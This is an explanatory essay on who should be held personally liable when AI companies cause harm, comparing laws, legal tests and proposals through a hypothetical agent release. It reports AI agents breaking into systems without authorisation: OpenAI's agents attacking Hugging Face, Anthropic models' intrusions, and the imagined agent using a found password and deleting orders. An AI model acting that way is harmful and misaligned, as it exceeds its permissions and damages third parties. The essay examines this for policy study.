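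California added to these rules in September 2026, when Newsom signed bills to create a pathway for outside audits of the top AI companies and a registry of AI auditors, the Los Angeles Times reports. Another state law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). That law stops a company from blaming the model but doesn't determine which person in the company should be held responsible.

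New York's legislature initially went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments appear to have removed the requirement to designate senior personnel along with the original protocol. They also cut the maximum penalties, which the developer pays, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

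SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for safety. California's present law has no such rule, and New York's seems not to either. The requirement would have been inexpensive, since a developer could have complied by writing down a name. It is less clear whether it would have achieved much, because the state could have punished only the company if the designated person neglected the job.

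### Fines on managers in China

Chinese law allows regulators to punish what it calls the directly responsible person in charge, along with other directly responsible staff. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services refer regulators to the penalties in the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Under the cybersecurity law as amended from January 2026, an individual can be fined up to 1 million yuan, roughly $140,000, in the most serious cases. The personal information law has the same maximum for serious violations. It also lets regulators temporarily ban the person from serving as a director, supervisor or senior manager, which could matter more to a rich executive than the fine.

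These rules are much narrower than a duty to keep frontier models safe. They punish failures such as inadequate network security or the unlawful handling of personal data, so an executive who releases a secure, lawfully trained model that can help build a weapon may not have breached them. The 2023 measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, not to a company's internal research and development. Someone could be punished for an internal evaluation that goes wrong only if it breached one of the other laws.

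Chinese regulators can fine individuals, but they decide who was directly responsible only after a breach, so an engineer may not know beforehand whether that will include her. Signatories of the European code assign responsibilities in advance, but no regulator can fine the people who hold them.

### Hacking by agents under existing American law

The breach of Hugging Face raised the question of whether the people behind an AI agent can be guilty of hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute, federal prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the act, as it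 stands, for such cases.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession. An American corporation can be guilty of what its employees do for it, so this is a good argument that OpenAI has escaped a rule that other companies face. But it does little to identify a guilty executive, because if human employees had broken into Hugging Face without their boss's knowledge, prosecutors would have charged the employees and perhaps the company, rather than the boss.

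Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents, any repeat would be knowing conduct. That may be too quick, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that a particular run is hacking a particular server, and the Justice Department's standard seems to require something close to knowledge of the specific hack. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants in a congressional panel similarly warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer just because its agent committed an unlawful act. Convicting an executive would be harder still, because prosecutors would have to prove what that executive knew.

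An executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritise enforcement against people who use AI agents for nefarious purposes, Baker McKenzie reports. That description fits a criminal who uses an agent better than a developer whose agent misbehaves without being told to.

Civil law is more flexible, since a claimant can allege negligence, a defective product or a deceptive business practice, but claimants usually sue the business. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel.

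Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they misled consumers and acted unfairly, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Uthmeier wants a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Naming Altman as a defendant may add little to the injunction, because an injunction against a company normally binds officers who know about it. It would matter more if the state won money from him personally.

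### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with these difficulties. It has three main parts, as MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, summarises them:

1. Operators would fall under provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
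2. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

In the summary, the clause on operators attributes recklessness to the agent, but courts have no settled way to decide whether software has consciously run a risk. Hawley seems to mean the human's recklessness. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the clause would extend an existing offence. The present act already punishes someone who recklessly damages a computer, but only if they intentionally accessed it without authorisation.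 Under the bill, knowingly running the agent would apparently replace the requirement of intentional unauthorised access.

For developers, "had reason to know" combined with a failure to take reasonable safeguards comes close to negligence, which is a low standard for a serious crime. Hawley has described a more demanding standard, under which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime, and he has spoken of agents designed "in a reckless fashion". The difference would decide some cases, such as one in which a developer never tests whether its new agent can break into servers, although its previous agent did so twice. The developer may not know what the new agent can do, but it has reason to know, so under the lower standard it could not protect itself by not testing.

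Murphy says that chief executives who build AI irresponsibly would "face prison time for the damage done by their products". Whether this is true depends on who counts as an operator or a developer, which is uncertain. To imprison a chief executive, a prosecutor would have to convict them as an individual. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to individuals as well as firms, but "developer" most naturally means the firm that builds the agent. Hawley's own account mentions corporations and users but not executives. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), his earlier GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, likewise imposes criminal penalties on "companies" whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

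Prosecutors could also try to convict a chief executive of aiding the offence or conspiring in it, but both normally require proof of intent. Or they could ask a court to apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which an officer with the power to prevent certain violations can be guilty without having taken part. If Congress wants chief executives to face prison, it would be much safer to write that into the bill.

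The clause on operators might apply more readily to a junior employee than to the chief executive. During an internal evaluation, the company is both developer and operator, but the engineer who starts the test is the person who most literally runs the agent. Dickinson Wright lists the employee who released the agent among the people who might be blamed. Unless the bill limits "operator" to the business, the result could be the same as after the Uber crash, when prosecutors charged the safety driver and nobody above her.

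The power to sue for an injunction may be the most useful part. An attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous series of tests without first proving which executive knew what. MeriTalk's summary does not limit this power to released models.

On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, so the bill's future is uncertain even though it has sponsors from both parties.

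### The White House accord and Anthropic's draft

Two days before Hawley and Murphy announced their bill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The committee gives a defined group of directors the job of overseeing safety, but the accord provides no penalty for them or the company if they neglect it.

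Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). He is right that nobody can enforce the accord as written. A company that falsely told investors it had kept the accord might break other laws, but the offence would be the false statement.

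Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law of its own design. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays reporting by Politico in October 2026, says the government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence. None of the reported terms assigns a duty to a named executive. Anthropic already assigns one in its voluntary policy, so it could hardly object that requiring this by law would be impractical.

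The measures compare as follows.

| Measure and status | Main duty | Person reached | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice; Act binding, code voluntary | Manage systemic risk; signatories assign four responsibilities | Code assigns roles to executives and directors, without personal liability | Fine on the company, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | None; officers and directors receive staff reports | Civil penalty on the company, up to $1 million per violation |
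| New York RAISE Act, as amended; takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Apparently none | Civil penalty on the company, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Chinese data and cybersecurity laws; in force | Protect networks and data | Directly responsible managers and staff | Fine of up to 1 million yuan; possible ban from senior posts |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; in force | Do not intentionally access computers without authorisation | Anyone with the required knowledge | Prison or fine; civil damages |
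| California SB 1047, before August 2024; amended, then vetoed | Certify compliance every year | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Prison for a deliberate lie |
| AI Agent Accountability Act; proposed October 2026 | Run agents without recklessness; build in reasonable safeguards | Operators and developers; unclear whether this includes executives | Criminal penalties, damages and injunctions |
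| Anthropic's draft federal bill; not enacted | Submit to outside evaluation | None in the reported terms | Government may block a release |
| White House accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Directors on the committee, without personal liability | None |

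## What test picks out the right person?

Laws written for AI mostly put duties on companies, so anyone who wants to hold an individual responsible has to borrow a test from another field. American food and drug law, aviation, British workplace safety law and moral philosophy each have one. The four tests can pick out different people on the same facts, as a hypothetical release shows.

### An imaginary release

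A developer has trained an AI agent that repairs its customers' software. Suppose the law forbids the company to release an agent without reasonable safeguards against breaking into computers, and the company breaks that law in the following way:

1. Three weeks before the launch, the research lead notices that the agent got stuck on a task, found a password in an old log file and used it to enter a system it had no permission to use. He adjusts the training, doesn't see the behaviour again and records it in his team's notes.
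2. The safety lead doesn't know about this. She recommends a three-week delay because her team hasn't finished testing what the agent does when it gets stuck.
3. The chief executive reads her recommendation, asks no questions about it and approves the launch.
4. Five days after the launch, the board's safety committee learns that he went ahead against her advice. It does nothing.
5. The outside trustees receive a briefing every quarter. The next one is two months away.

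On the tenth day, a pharmacy chain asks the agent to fix its stock database. The agent gets stuck, finds a supplier's password and uses it to enter the supplier's ordering system. It deletes three days of orders, so some patients go without insulin.

### The power to prevent or correct

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two criminal cases about food and drugs. In the first, the Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

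Justice Frankfurter reasoned for the majority that a company can act only through individuals. If prosecutors could reach only the company, an illicit business might treat its fines as a licence fee. He accepted that the law would sometimes be hard on people who did not know they were doing anything wrong. But Congress had preferred to put that hardship on those who could at least find out what the rules required, rather than on a helpless public. The offence therefore covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment. Frankfurter declined to say which employees that meant, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

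Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that there was no evidence Dotterweich had taken part in the shipments or known about them, so his guilt rested only on his position. Murphy accepted that Congress could choose to punish officers this way, but thought it had to warn them clearly. Congress had deleted a clause in earlier drafts of the law that covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts. He also thought the constitutional system was meant to avoid leaving the limits of a crime to the good sense of prosecutors.

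Thirty years later, in *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court said more about what an officer must have failed to do. Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. In March 1972, inspectors found that conditions had improved but rodents had still contaminated some of the food. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

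Park said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. The Court upheld his conviction. It held that prosecutors make a sufficient initial case if they show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Officers have a duty to seek out violations as well as to fix the ones they hear about. An officer who claims he was powerless must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

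The Court also allowed the jury to hear about the 1970 letter, because it showed that Park had reason to doubt his system of delegation, since almost the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. Park had received two written warnings by the time of the last inspection, which makes *Dotterweich* the harsher precedent, even though people often cite *Park* as a case about an officer who didn't know.

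Three justices dissented in *Park*. Justice Stewart agreed with the majority's standard, which he read as a form of negligence, but objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jury. The judge had told jurors to convict if Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find him guilty if they thought him guilty. Park's fine was small, but a conviction under the same instructions could have led to a year in prison, or up to three years if it was a second conviction.

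If the doctrine applied to the pharmacy case, a prosecutor would start with the chief executive. He could have stopped the launch, and the safety lead's recommendation had warned him that something might be wrong. The committee could not have prevented a launch it hadn't heard about. But from the fifth day to the tenth it could have told him to withdraw the agent, so its members may have failed to correct the violation promptly. The safety lead had little power because she could only advise.

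The research lead is a harder case. He couldn't cancel the launch, but perhaps he could have refused to hand over the model until someone had investigated the stolen password. The Court said in *Park* that more than one person can be responsible, so a prosecutor could try to charge him as well.

### Final authority, money and staff

Aviation regulators make companies choose the responsible person before anything goes wrong. The American rule is 14 CFR 5.25, which the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2015), introduced for airlines and revised in 2024. Each airline must identify an "accountable executive" who, whatever other jobs he or she has:

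- is the final authority over the operations that the airline's certificate allows
- controls the money those operations need
- controls the staff they need
- keeps ultimate responsibility for how safely they run.

The accountable executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance and orders improvements where it is substandard. The executive also appoints managers to look for hazards, monitor the safeguards and report back. The rule sets no personal penalty for an executive who does these jobs badly.

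The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, uses a similar definition. Its safety manual, excerpted by Uniting Aviation, defines the accountable executive as "a single, identifiable person" responsible for the performance of the safety management system. ICAO's standards also require a separate safety manager, who implements the system, according to *Safety Accountabilities and Responsibilities*.

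Airlines and manufacturers resisted parts of the American rule. Three trade associations argued that the safety manager was better suited than the accountable executive to be responsible for implementing the system, and Bombardier, an aircraft maker, wanted more freedom to divide the tasks. The FAA let airlines use a team for the daily work but insisted on one executive at the top, so that senior management would be closely involved in safety.

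The same argument came up again when the FAA extended safety management to airports. One commenter thought an airport could designate an organisational structure, rather than a person, as accountable. *Airport Safety Management System* (2023) rejected that reading. It also barred airports from passing the role down to an operational manager, because "accountability cannot be delegated". The FAA expected most airports to designate their manager or director.

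In 2024, the regulator extended the rules to charter and air tour operators, among others. EAA's *FAA Releases Final Safety Management System Rule* reports the association's concern that such a system may not scale down well to small operators, including those with a single pilot. Naming an accountable executive does little for a company of one, but is more useful in a large organisation, where several people could plausibly say that someone else was in charge.

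In the pharmacy case, the accountable executive is the chief executive, whether or not he read the safety lead's recommendation. This assumes he really controls the budget and the staff. If the developer belonged to a larger company that set its budget, he might not meet the condition about money, and the right person might be someone at the parent company. The FAA's *AC 120-92B* (2015), a guidance document, has flowcharts to help different kinds of organisation choose their accountable executive.

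The same guidance includes sample worksheets for assessing a hazard. Whoever has the authority to accept the risk signs the sheet and marks whether the risk is acceptable, both before and after the company adds safeguards. With a sheet like this, the chief executive would have had to sign next to the unfinished tests.

### Consent, connivance or neglect

Under section 37 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act* (1974), when a company commits an offence, an officer is also guilty if it happened with the officer's consent or connivance, or was attributable to the officer's neglect. Consent ordinarily means knowing about the breach and agreeing to it. Connivance means knowing about it and letting it continue. Neglect means failing to do something the officer had a duty to do. The section covers any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer", and anyone purporting to act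 as one.

A prosecutor therefore has to prove something about the officer's conduct, not just that the officer held a senior title. But case law has confirmed that directors can't avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they never hear about problems, according to *Legal responsibilities of employers*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. A convicted officer can be fined or imprisoned, and the court can disqualify him or her from being a director without further investigation.

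If section 37 applied to the pharmacy case, the chief executive's neglect would be easier to prove than his consent. He consented to the launch without knowing about the stolen password, so it would be hard to prove that he consented to releasing an agent with inadequate safeguards. But the safety lead had told him that her team hadn't finished testing the situation in which the agent later did the damage, and he didn't ask her about it.

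The committee members might be guilty of neglect for doing nothing for five days. Their position would be worse if they had designed the procedure so that they heard about launches only afterwards. The HSE says that board members are collectively responsible for health and safety leadership, but that a director with specific safety responsibilities may commit an offence by neglecting them.

The research lead knew the most and told nobody above him. That could be neglect if his job included reporting such results and he counts as a manager or similar officer. Section 37 doesn't define those words, and a court might well decide that someone who runs experiments is not senior enough. The safety lead has a good defence, because following her advice might have prevented the harm. A prosecutor could still ask why she hadn't requested the research team's unexplained results.

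### Control and knowledge

Moral philosophers usually blame someone for an outcome only if the person had control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who argued that people act involuntarily when they act under force or through ignorance, unless they are to blame for their ignorance, as drunks are. Thompson's test for public officials belongs to the same tradition.

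On a strict reading, nobody in the pharmacy case meets both conditions for the launch. The research lead knew about the stolen password but couldn't stop the launch. The chief executive could stop it but didn't know about the password. The safety lead didn't know about the password either, and didn't have the final say.

There are two ways to avoid concluding that nobody is to blame. One is to describe more precisely what each person did. The research lead had no control over the launch, but he had full control over whether to tell the safety lead what he had seen. If he understood why it mattered, he is responsible for keeping quiet, which is less serious than releasing a dangerous agent.

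The other is to apply Aristotle's exception to the chief executive. He didn't know about the password, but he had a written warning and could have asked what was behind it. Some philosophers think ignorance is blameworthy whenever a reasonable person would have asked, and others only when the person knowingly decided not to find out. On the second view, a chief executive who considered calling the safety lead and decided he would rather not know is to blame, but one who never thought of calling is not. That seems too lenient for someone whose job includes approving launches, since it excuses the executives who think least about safety.

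### Why the answers differ

The table shows whom each test would select in the pharmacy case.

| Person | Power to prevent or correct (*Park*) | Accountable executive (aviation) | Consent, connivance or neglect (section 37) | Control and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Possibly, if he could hold back the model | No | Possibly neglect, if he counts as a manager | For keeping quiet, but not for the launch |
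| Safety lead | Probably not, since she could only advise | No | Probably not | No |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, if he controls money and staff | Probably neglect | Yes, if he should have asked |
| Board committee | Possibly, from the fifth day | No | Possibly neglect, from the fifth day | For leaving the agent in use, if they should have asked |
| Trustees | No | No | No | No |

The tests differ mainly because they have different purposes. An aviation regulator wants someone who can spend money and move staff to make flights safer, and doesn't need to prove that this person did anything wrong. A British prosecutor wants to punish an officer, so she has to show what the officer did or failed to do. American food and drug law is meant to protect consumers who can't inspect a warehouse themselves, so courts accept some hardship to officers. Philosophers want to know who deserves blame, which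 matters even if no one will be punished.

Three small changes to the facts would alter most of the table but not the aviation column. If the research lead had told the chief executive about the password, the chief executive would clearly meet all four tests. If the safety lead had held a veto and chosen not to use it, a prosecutor could charge her under *Park*. If the agent had deleted the orders on the second day, the committee would have had no chance to correct anything.

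This makes the aviation test the most useful for choosing someone in advance. Before a launch, a regulator or board can check who controls the money and staff, but nobody can know who will neglect a warning. The test is a poor guide to punishment, though, because it would select the same chief executive even if he had asked every sensible question and his staff had lied to him. To punish him fairly, a court would also need evidence of fault, such as the neglect that section 37 requires.

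### Knowledge at the bottom, authority at the top

The pharmacy case is difficult because the person who knew about the danger and the person who could stop the launch were several levels apart. This is likely to be common in AI development. Anyone who looked could see the mouse droppings in Acme's warehouse. In a training run, the sign of danger may be a few lines in a very long log, and perhaps only a researcher who works on that model would see why they matter. Information also gets lost as people summarise it for their superiors. The research lead's notes described a stolen password, but the recommendation that reached the chief executive mentioned only unfinished tests.

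The number of things to watch matters too. In *Park*, the US Supreme Court said in a footnote that even if an executive could not fully control daily conditions in Acme's 874 shops, he could still prevent or promptly fix basic sanitary violations in 16 warehouses. Major model releases are more like the warehouses, because there are few enough for a chief executive to look into each one, while internal tests are more like the shops. During the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, Slabe reports. No chief executive could have followed all that as it happened. A chief executive's claim to have been powerless should therefore be a weaker defence for a release than for a single internal test, though he or she would still be responsible for having a system that catches dangerous tests.

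One way to close the gap is to require people to report upwards. Under the FAA rule, every manager must advise the accountable executive on how well the safety system is working, and the managers who run the system must report to the executive regularly. The FAA adds that these managers need enough independence to have direct access to the executive. Otherwise, someone in between could soften their reports.

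An AI developer could adopt a narrower rule, such as requiring anyone who sees a model enter a system without permission to tell the safety lead and the chief executive within a day. If the research lead had obeyed that rule, the chief executive would have had knowledge as well as control when he approved the launch. If the research lead had kept quiet, he would have broken a specific duty that was entirely within his control. Either way, someone would have met both of the philosophers' conditions.

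If the threshold for reporting is too low, the chief executive will receive hundreds of warnings and read none carefully. People may also hesitate to put a problem in writing. When the FAA proposed its airport rule, many airports warned that they might have to disclose their staff's hazard reports under state freedom of information laws, which could make the reporting system less effective. The FAA responded by limiting what airports must submit to it, but acknowledged that claimants might still obtain the reports in a civil lawsuit. A research lead who emails the chief executive about a stolen password is also creating evidence, like the 1970 letter that was used against Park.

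The other way is to require the people with authority to ask. A rule could require a chief executive to ask for the most worrying unexplained result before each launch, and to keep a record of the answer. In the pharmacy case, the safety lead would have had to ask the research lead, who knew the answer.

A duty to inquire also helps when nobody lower in the company knows about the problem. According to Slabe, Anthropic did not notice its models' three intrusions into other organisations when they happened. It found them after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review its past evaluations. Researchers could not have reported intrusions they hadn't seen, but an executive who controlled staff and money could have ordered that review earlier.

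## Should it be the chief executive?

In the pharmacy case, every test suggested that the chief executive was responsible, some more strongly than others. Several writers would make this the general rule, so that when an AI company endangers the public, the people who run it are the first considered for legal responsibility.

### Why the top job stands out

A chief executive can normally postpone a launch when nobody lower down can. The chief executive also sets the budget, which determines whether the safety team has enough people to finish its tests by the launch date. Few employees gain as much if the launch goes well. A company can rename its head of safety, divide that job among three people or give it to someone junior, but it can't easily obscure who its chief executive is, because investors, lenders and customers need to know who is in charge.

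The law would still have to specify which post carries the responsibility. Chief executives signed the White House accord for five of the six companies, but Greg Brockman, a co-founder, signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

In a doctoral thesis, Kutter analysed enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies and found that the choice of chief executive affected how often and how seriously companies broke the law. The effect was stronger for offences such as those against workers or the environment than for financial ones. When companies misreported their accounts, the chief financial officer mattered more. Releasing a dangerous model seems more like an environmental offence than a financial one, so these results modestly favour making the chief executive responsible for safety.

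### What Tsetis and Baker would punish

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, recalls that he was legally responsible if his supplements hurt anyone, and that this kept him awake at night. He wants consequences for AI leaders who:

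- know that their systems pose serious risks and release them anyway
- give their safety teams too little money, or ignore their warnings
- hide problems from regulators and the public.

He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. He writes about "leaders" and the individuals behind a decision, so a head of research could be liable too, but a chief executive is best placed to do all three things.

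Tsetis argues that personal exposure makes a leader worry about risks beyond the tests on a safety checklist. Such a leader will want to hear about problems early, before subordinates play them down. In the pharmacy case, the failure was that the chief executive never heard about the stolen password. But the evidence is one founder's memory of a business that succeeded. His investments could make him more believable, since liability might cost him money, but he also thinks it would help the companies he partly owns by winning the public's trust.

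In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) proposes criminal penalties for AI leaders who push ahead without the necessary safeguards. He explicitly includes testing, so his proposal covers internal deployment more clearly than Tsetis's does. A second version, published two days later, names chief executives in its title, *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*.

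If Baker means the comparison to drunk driving literally, a chief executive who approved a reckless test would be guilty even if nothing went wrong, just as police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone. But his examples all involve harm: an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes crashes, falsifies the trial data for a dangerous drug, or ruins a bank's records. The comparison is also weaker than it looks because a driver can know the legal limit for alcohol, but nobody has set a similar limit for missing safeguards.

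Baker thinks existing laws are enough. He looks to state prosecutors and civil suits because he doesn't trust the Justice Department under President Trump. His view seems too optimistic for hacking, because the main federal statute requires proof of what the defendant knew. The car crashes might be easier to prosecute, because states already punish people who kill recklessly.

*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an essay in Common Dreams, goes further than either. It suggests that top officers would adopt many more safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever an autonomous system they created committed a cyberattack. Read literally, this would convict even a chief executive who had taken every sensible precaution, an outcome Tsetis expressly rejects.

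### Signing for the accounts

Tsetis points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors may already have to answer for it personally, so accounting offers a test of his idea. In 2002, after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its accounts.

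Under section 302, the two officers certify that the company's filings contain no material misstatements or omissions. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls, which must be designed to bring important information to them, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, enforces this section through civil cases. Section 906 requires a second certificate stating that the report complies fully with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that it is false commits a crime. The Justice Department also took the view, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2003), that an executive who wilfully fails to file the certificate could face up to ten years in prison.

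No chief executive of a large company can check its accounts alone, so many chief executives asked their subordinates to sign as well. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports a survey of 555 finance officials, over two-thirds of whom had to certify the information they supplied. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, describes a later survey of about 100 companies. Most commonly, 11 to 20 people signed beneath the two top officers, but at 19% of the companies more than 50 did, including division presidents, tax staff and the general counsel. Compliance Week notes that the law requires none of these extra signatures. According to Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), the extra certifications grew more detailed and complex every year.

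FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that the buck may stop somewhere else, or that "no one knows where it stops". An experiment in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) supports this worry. Participants felt less responsible for reporting a superior's fraud, and less inclined to report it, if the superior had signed a certificate that there was no fraud. The experiment measured intentions, and real employees might behave differently. Still, in the hospital case, the engineer who saw the head of safety certify that testing was complete might well have decided that the gap was no longer her problem.

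Senator Paul Sarbanes, one of the Act's two sponsors, told a more encouraging story, reported in FM magazine's *Lawmakers reflect on Sarbanes-Oxley's effect on corporate culture*. An internal auditor told Sarbanes that he could never get in to see the chief executive before the Act, but could walk straight into the office afterwards. This is only one anecdote, and Sarbanes was praising his own law, but it matches the effect that Tsetis predicts.

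It is unclear whether the signatures made accounts more accurate. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and concluded that reporting quality appeared to have risen, but that research could not establish that the Act was the cause. The Act applied to all large public companies, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with, and stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time. The more convincing evidence concerns section 404, which requires outside auditors to check a company's internal controls. Companies worth just over $75 million, which had to comply in 2004, reported more conservatively than those worth just under that amount, which did not have to.

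Studies disagree about the effect of certification. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found that investors didn't react to the deadline, whether or not a company certified. Coates and Srinivasan cite another study that found the opposite. Share prices also don't show whether executives asked more questions before signing. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings, but this may be because honest companies were more willing to volunteer.

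Cunningham (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that regulators should give more weight to officers' certificates, and that Congress should reconsider the audits of internal controls. The research supports the audits more than the signatures, though investors in smaller companies reacted as if the audits cost more than they were worth. This suggests that an AI chief executive's signature would be most useful alongside an outside check of the company's safety process.

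Regulators have seldom punished a false certificate on its own. Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions from 2020 to 2024 that accused chief executives or finance chiefs of breaking the rule that implements section 302. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. Most of the accused officers worked for small companies, and the SEC usually added the charge to a fraud case. It has never brought a case solely because an officer certified negligently, although the Steinbergs read the rule as covering negligence. They attribute the small number of cases to a deliberate policy of sparing executives of large companies, though it could also mean that few officers sign false certificates.

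Some of these cases need no expertise to understand. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint in which the SEC alleged that a chief executive had signed a certificate without reading the filing. A prosecutor could make the same accusation against an AI executive who signed a risk report without reading it.

Criminal prosecutions under section 906 also seem to be rare, though nobody appears to publish a count. An early and prominent one failed when an Alabama jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, founder of the health-care company HealthSouth, of all charges, even though several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty (The New York Sun, *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*). Carter Ledyard reports that shareholders have tried and failed to use inaccurate certificates as evidence that officers intended to deceive.

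### The coal executive who went to prison

Don Blankenship was the chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. An explosion there on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards and to defraud safety regulators, with making false statements to the SEC about Massey's safety record, and with securities fraud. They did not charge him with causing the miners' deaths.

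In *US v. Donald Blankenship*, Judge Wynn (2017) set out the evidence for the appeal court in the light most favourable to the prosecution, because the jury had convicted. Inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone, many involving poor ventilation and combustible dust. Blankenship received daily reports of them, and a senior safety official warned him that the violations posed serious risks. Blankenship told the mine's manager that breaking the safety laws and paying the fines was cheaper than complying. He had a section reopened although it lacked a legal airway, and told supervisors to produce coal and worry about ventilation later. His staff advised him that the mine had too few workers to operate safely, but Massey cut more jobs there less than two months before the explosion, a decision he would have had to approve.

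In December 2015, the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the safety standards and acquitted him of everything else. He received the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017) explains that his offence was a misdemeanour, while the other charges included felonies. The law therefore treated what he told investors as potentially more serious than the danger to his miners, which supports Tsetis's complaint about how it treats AI executives.

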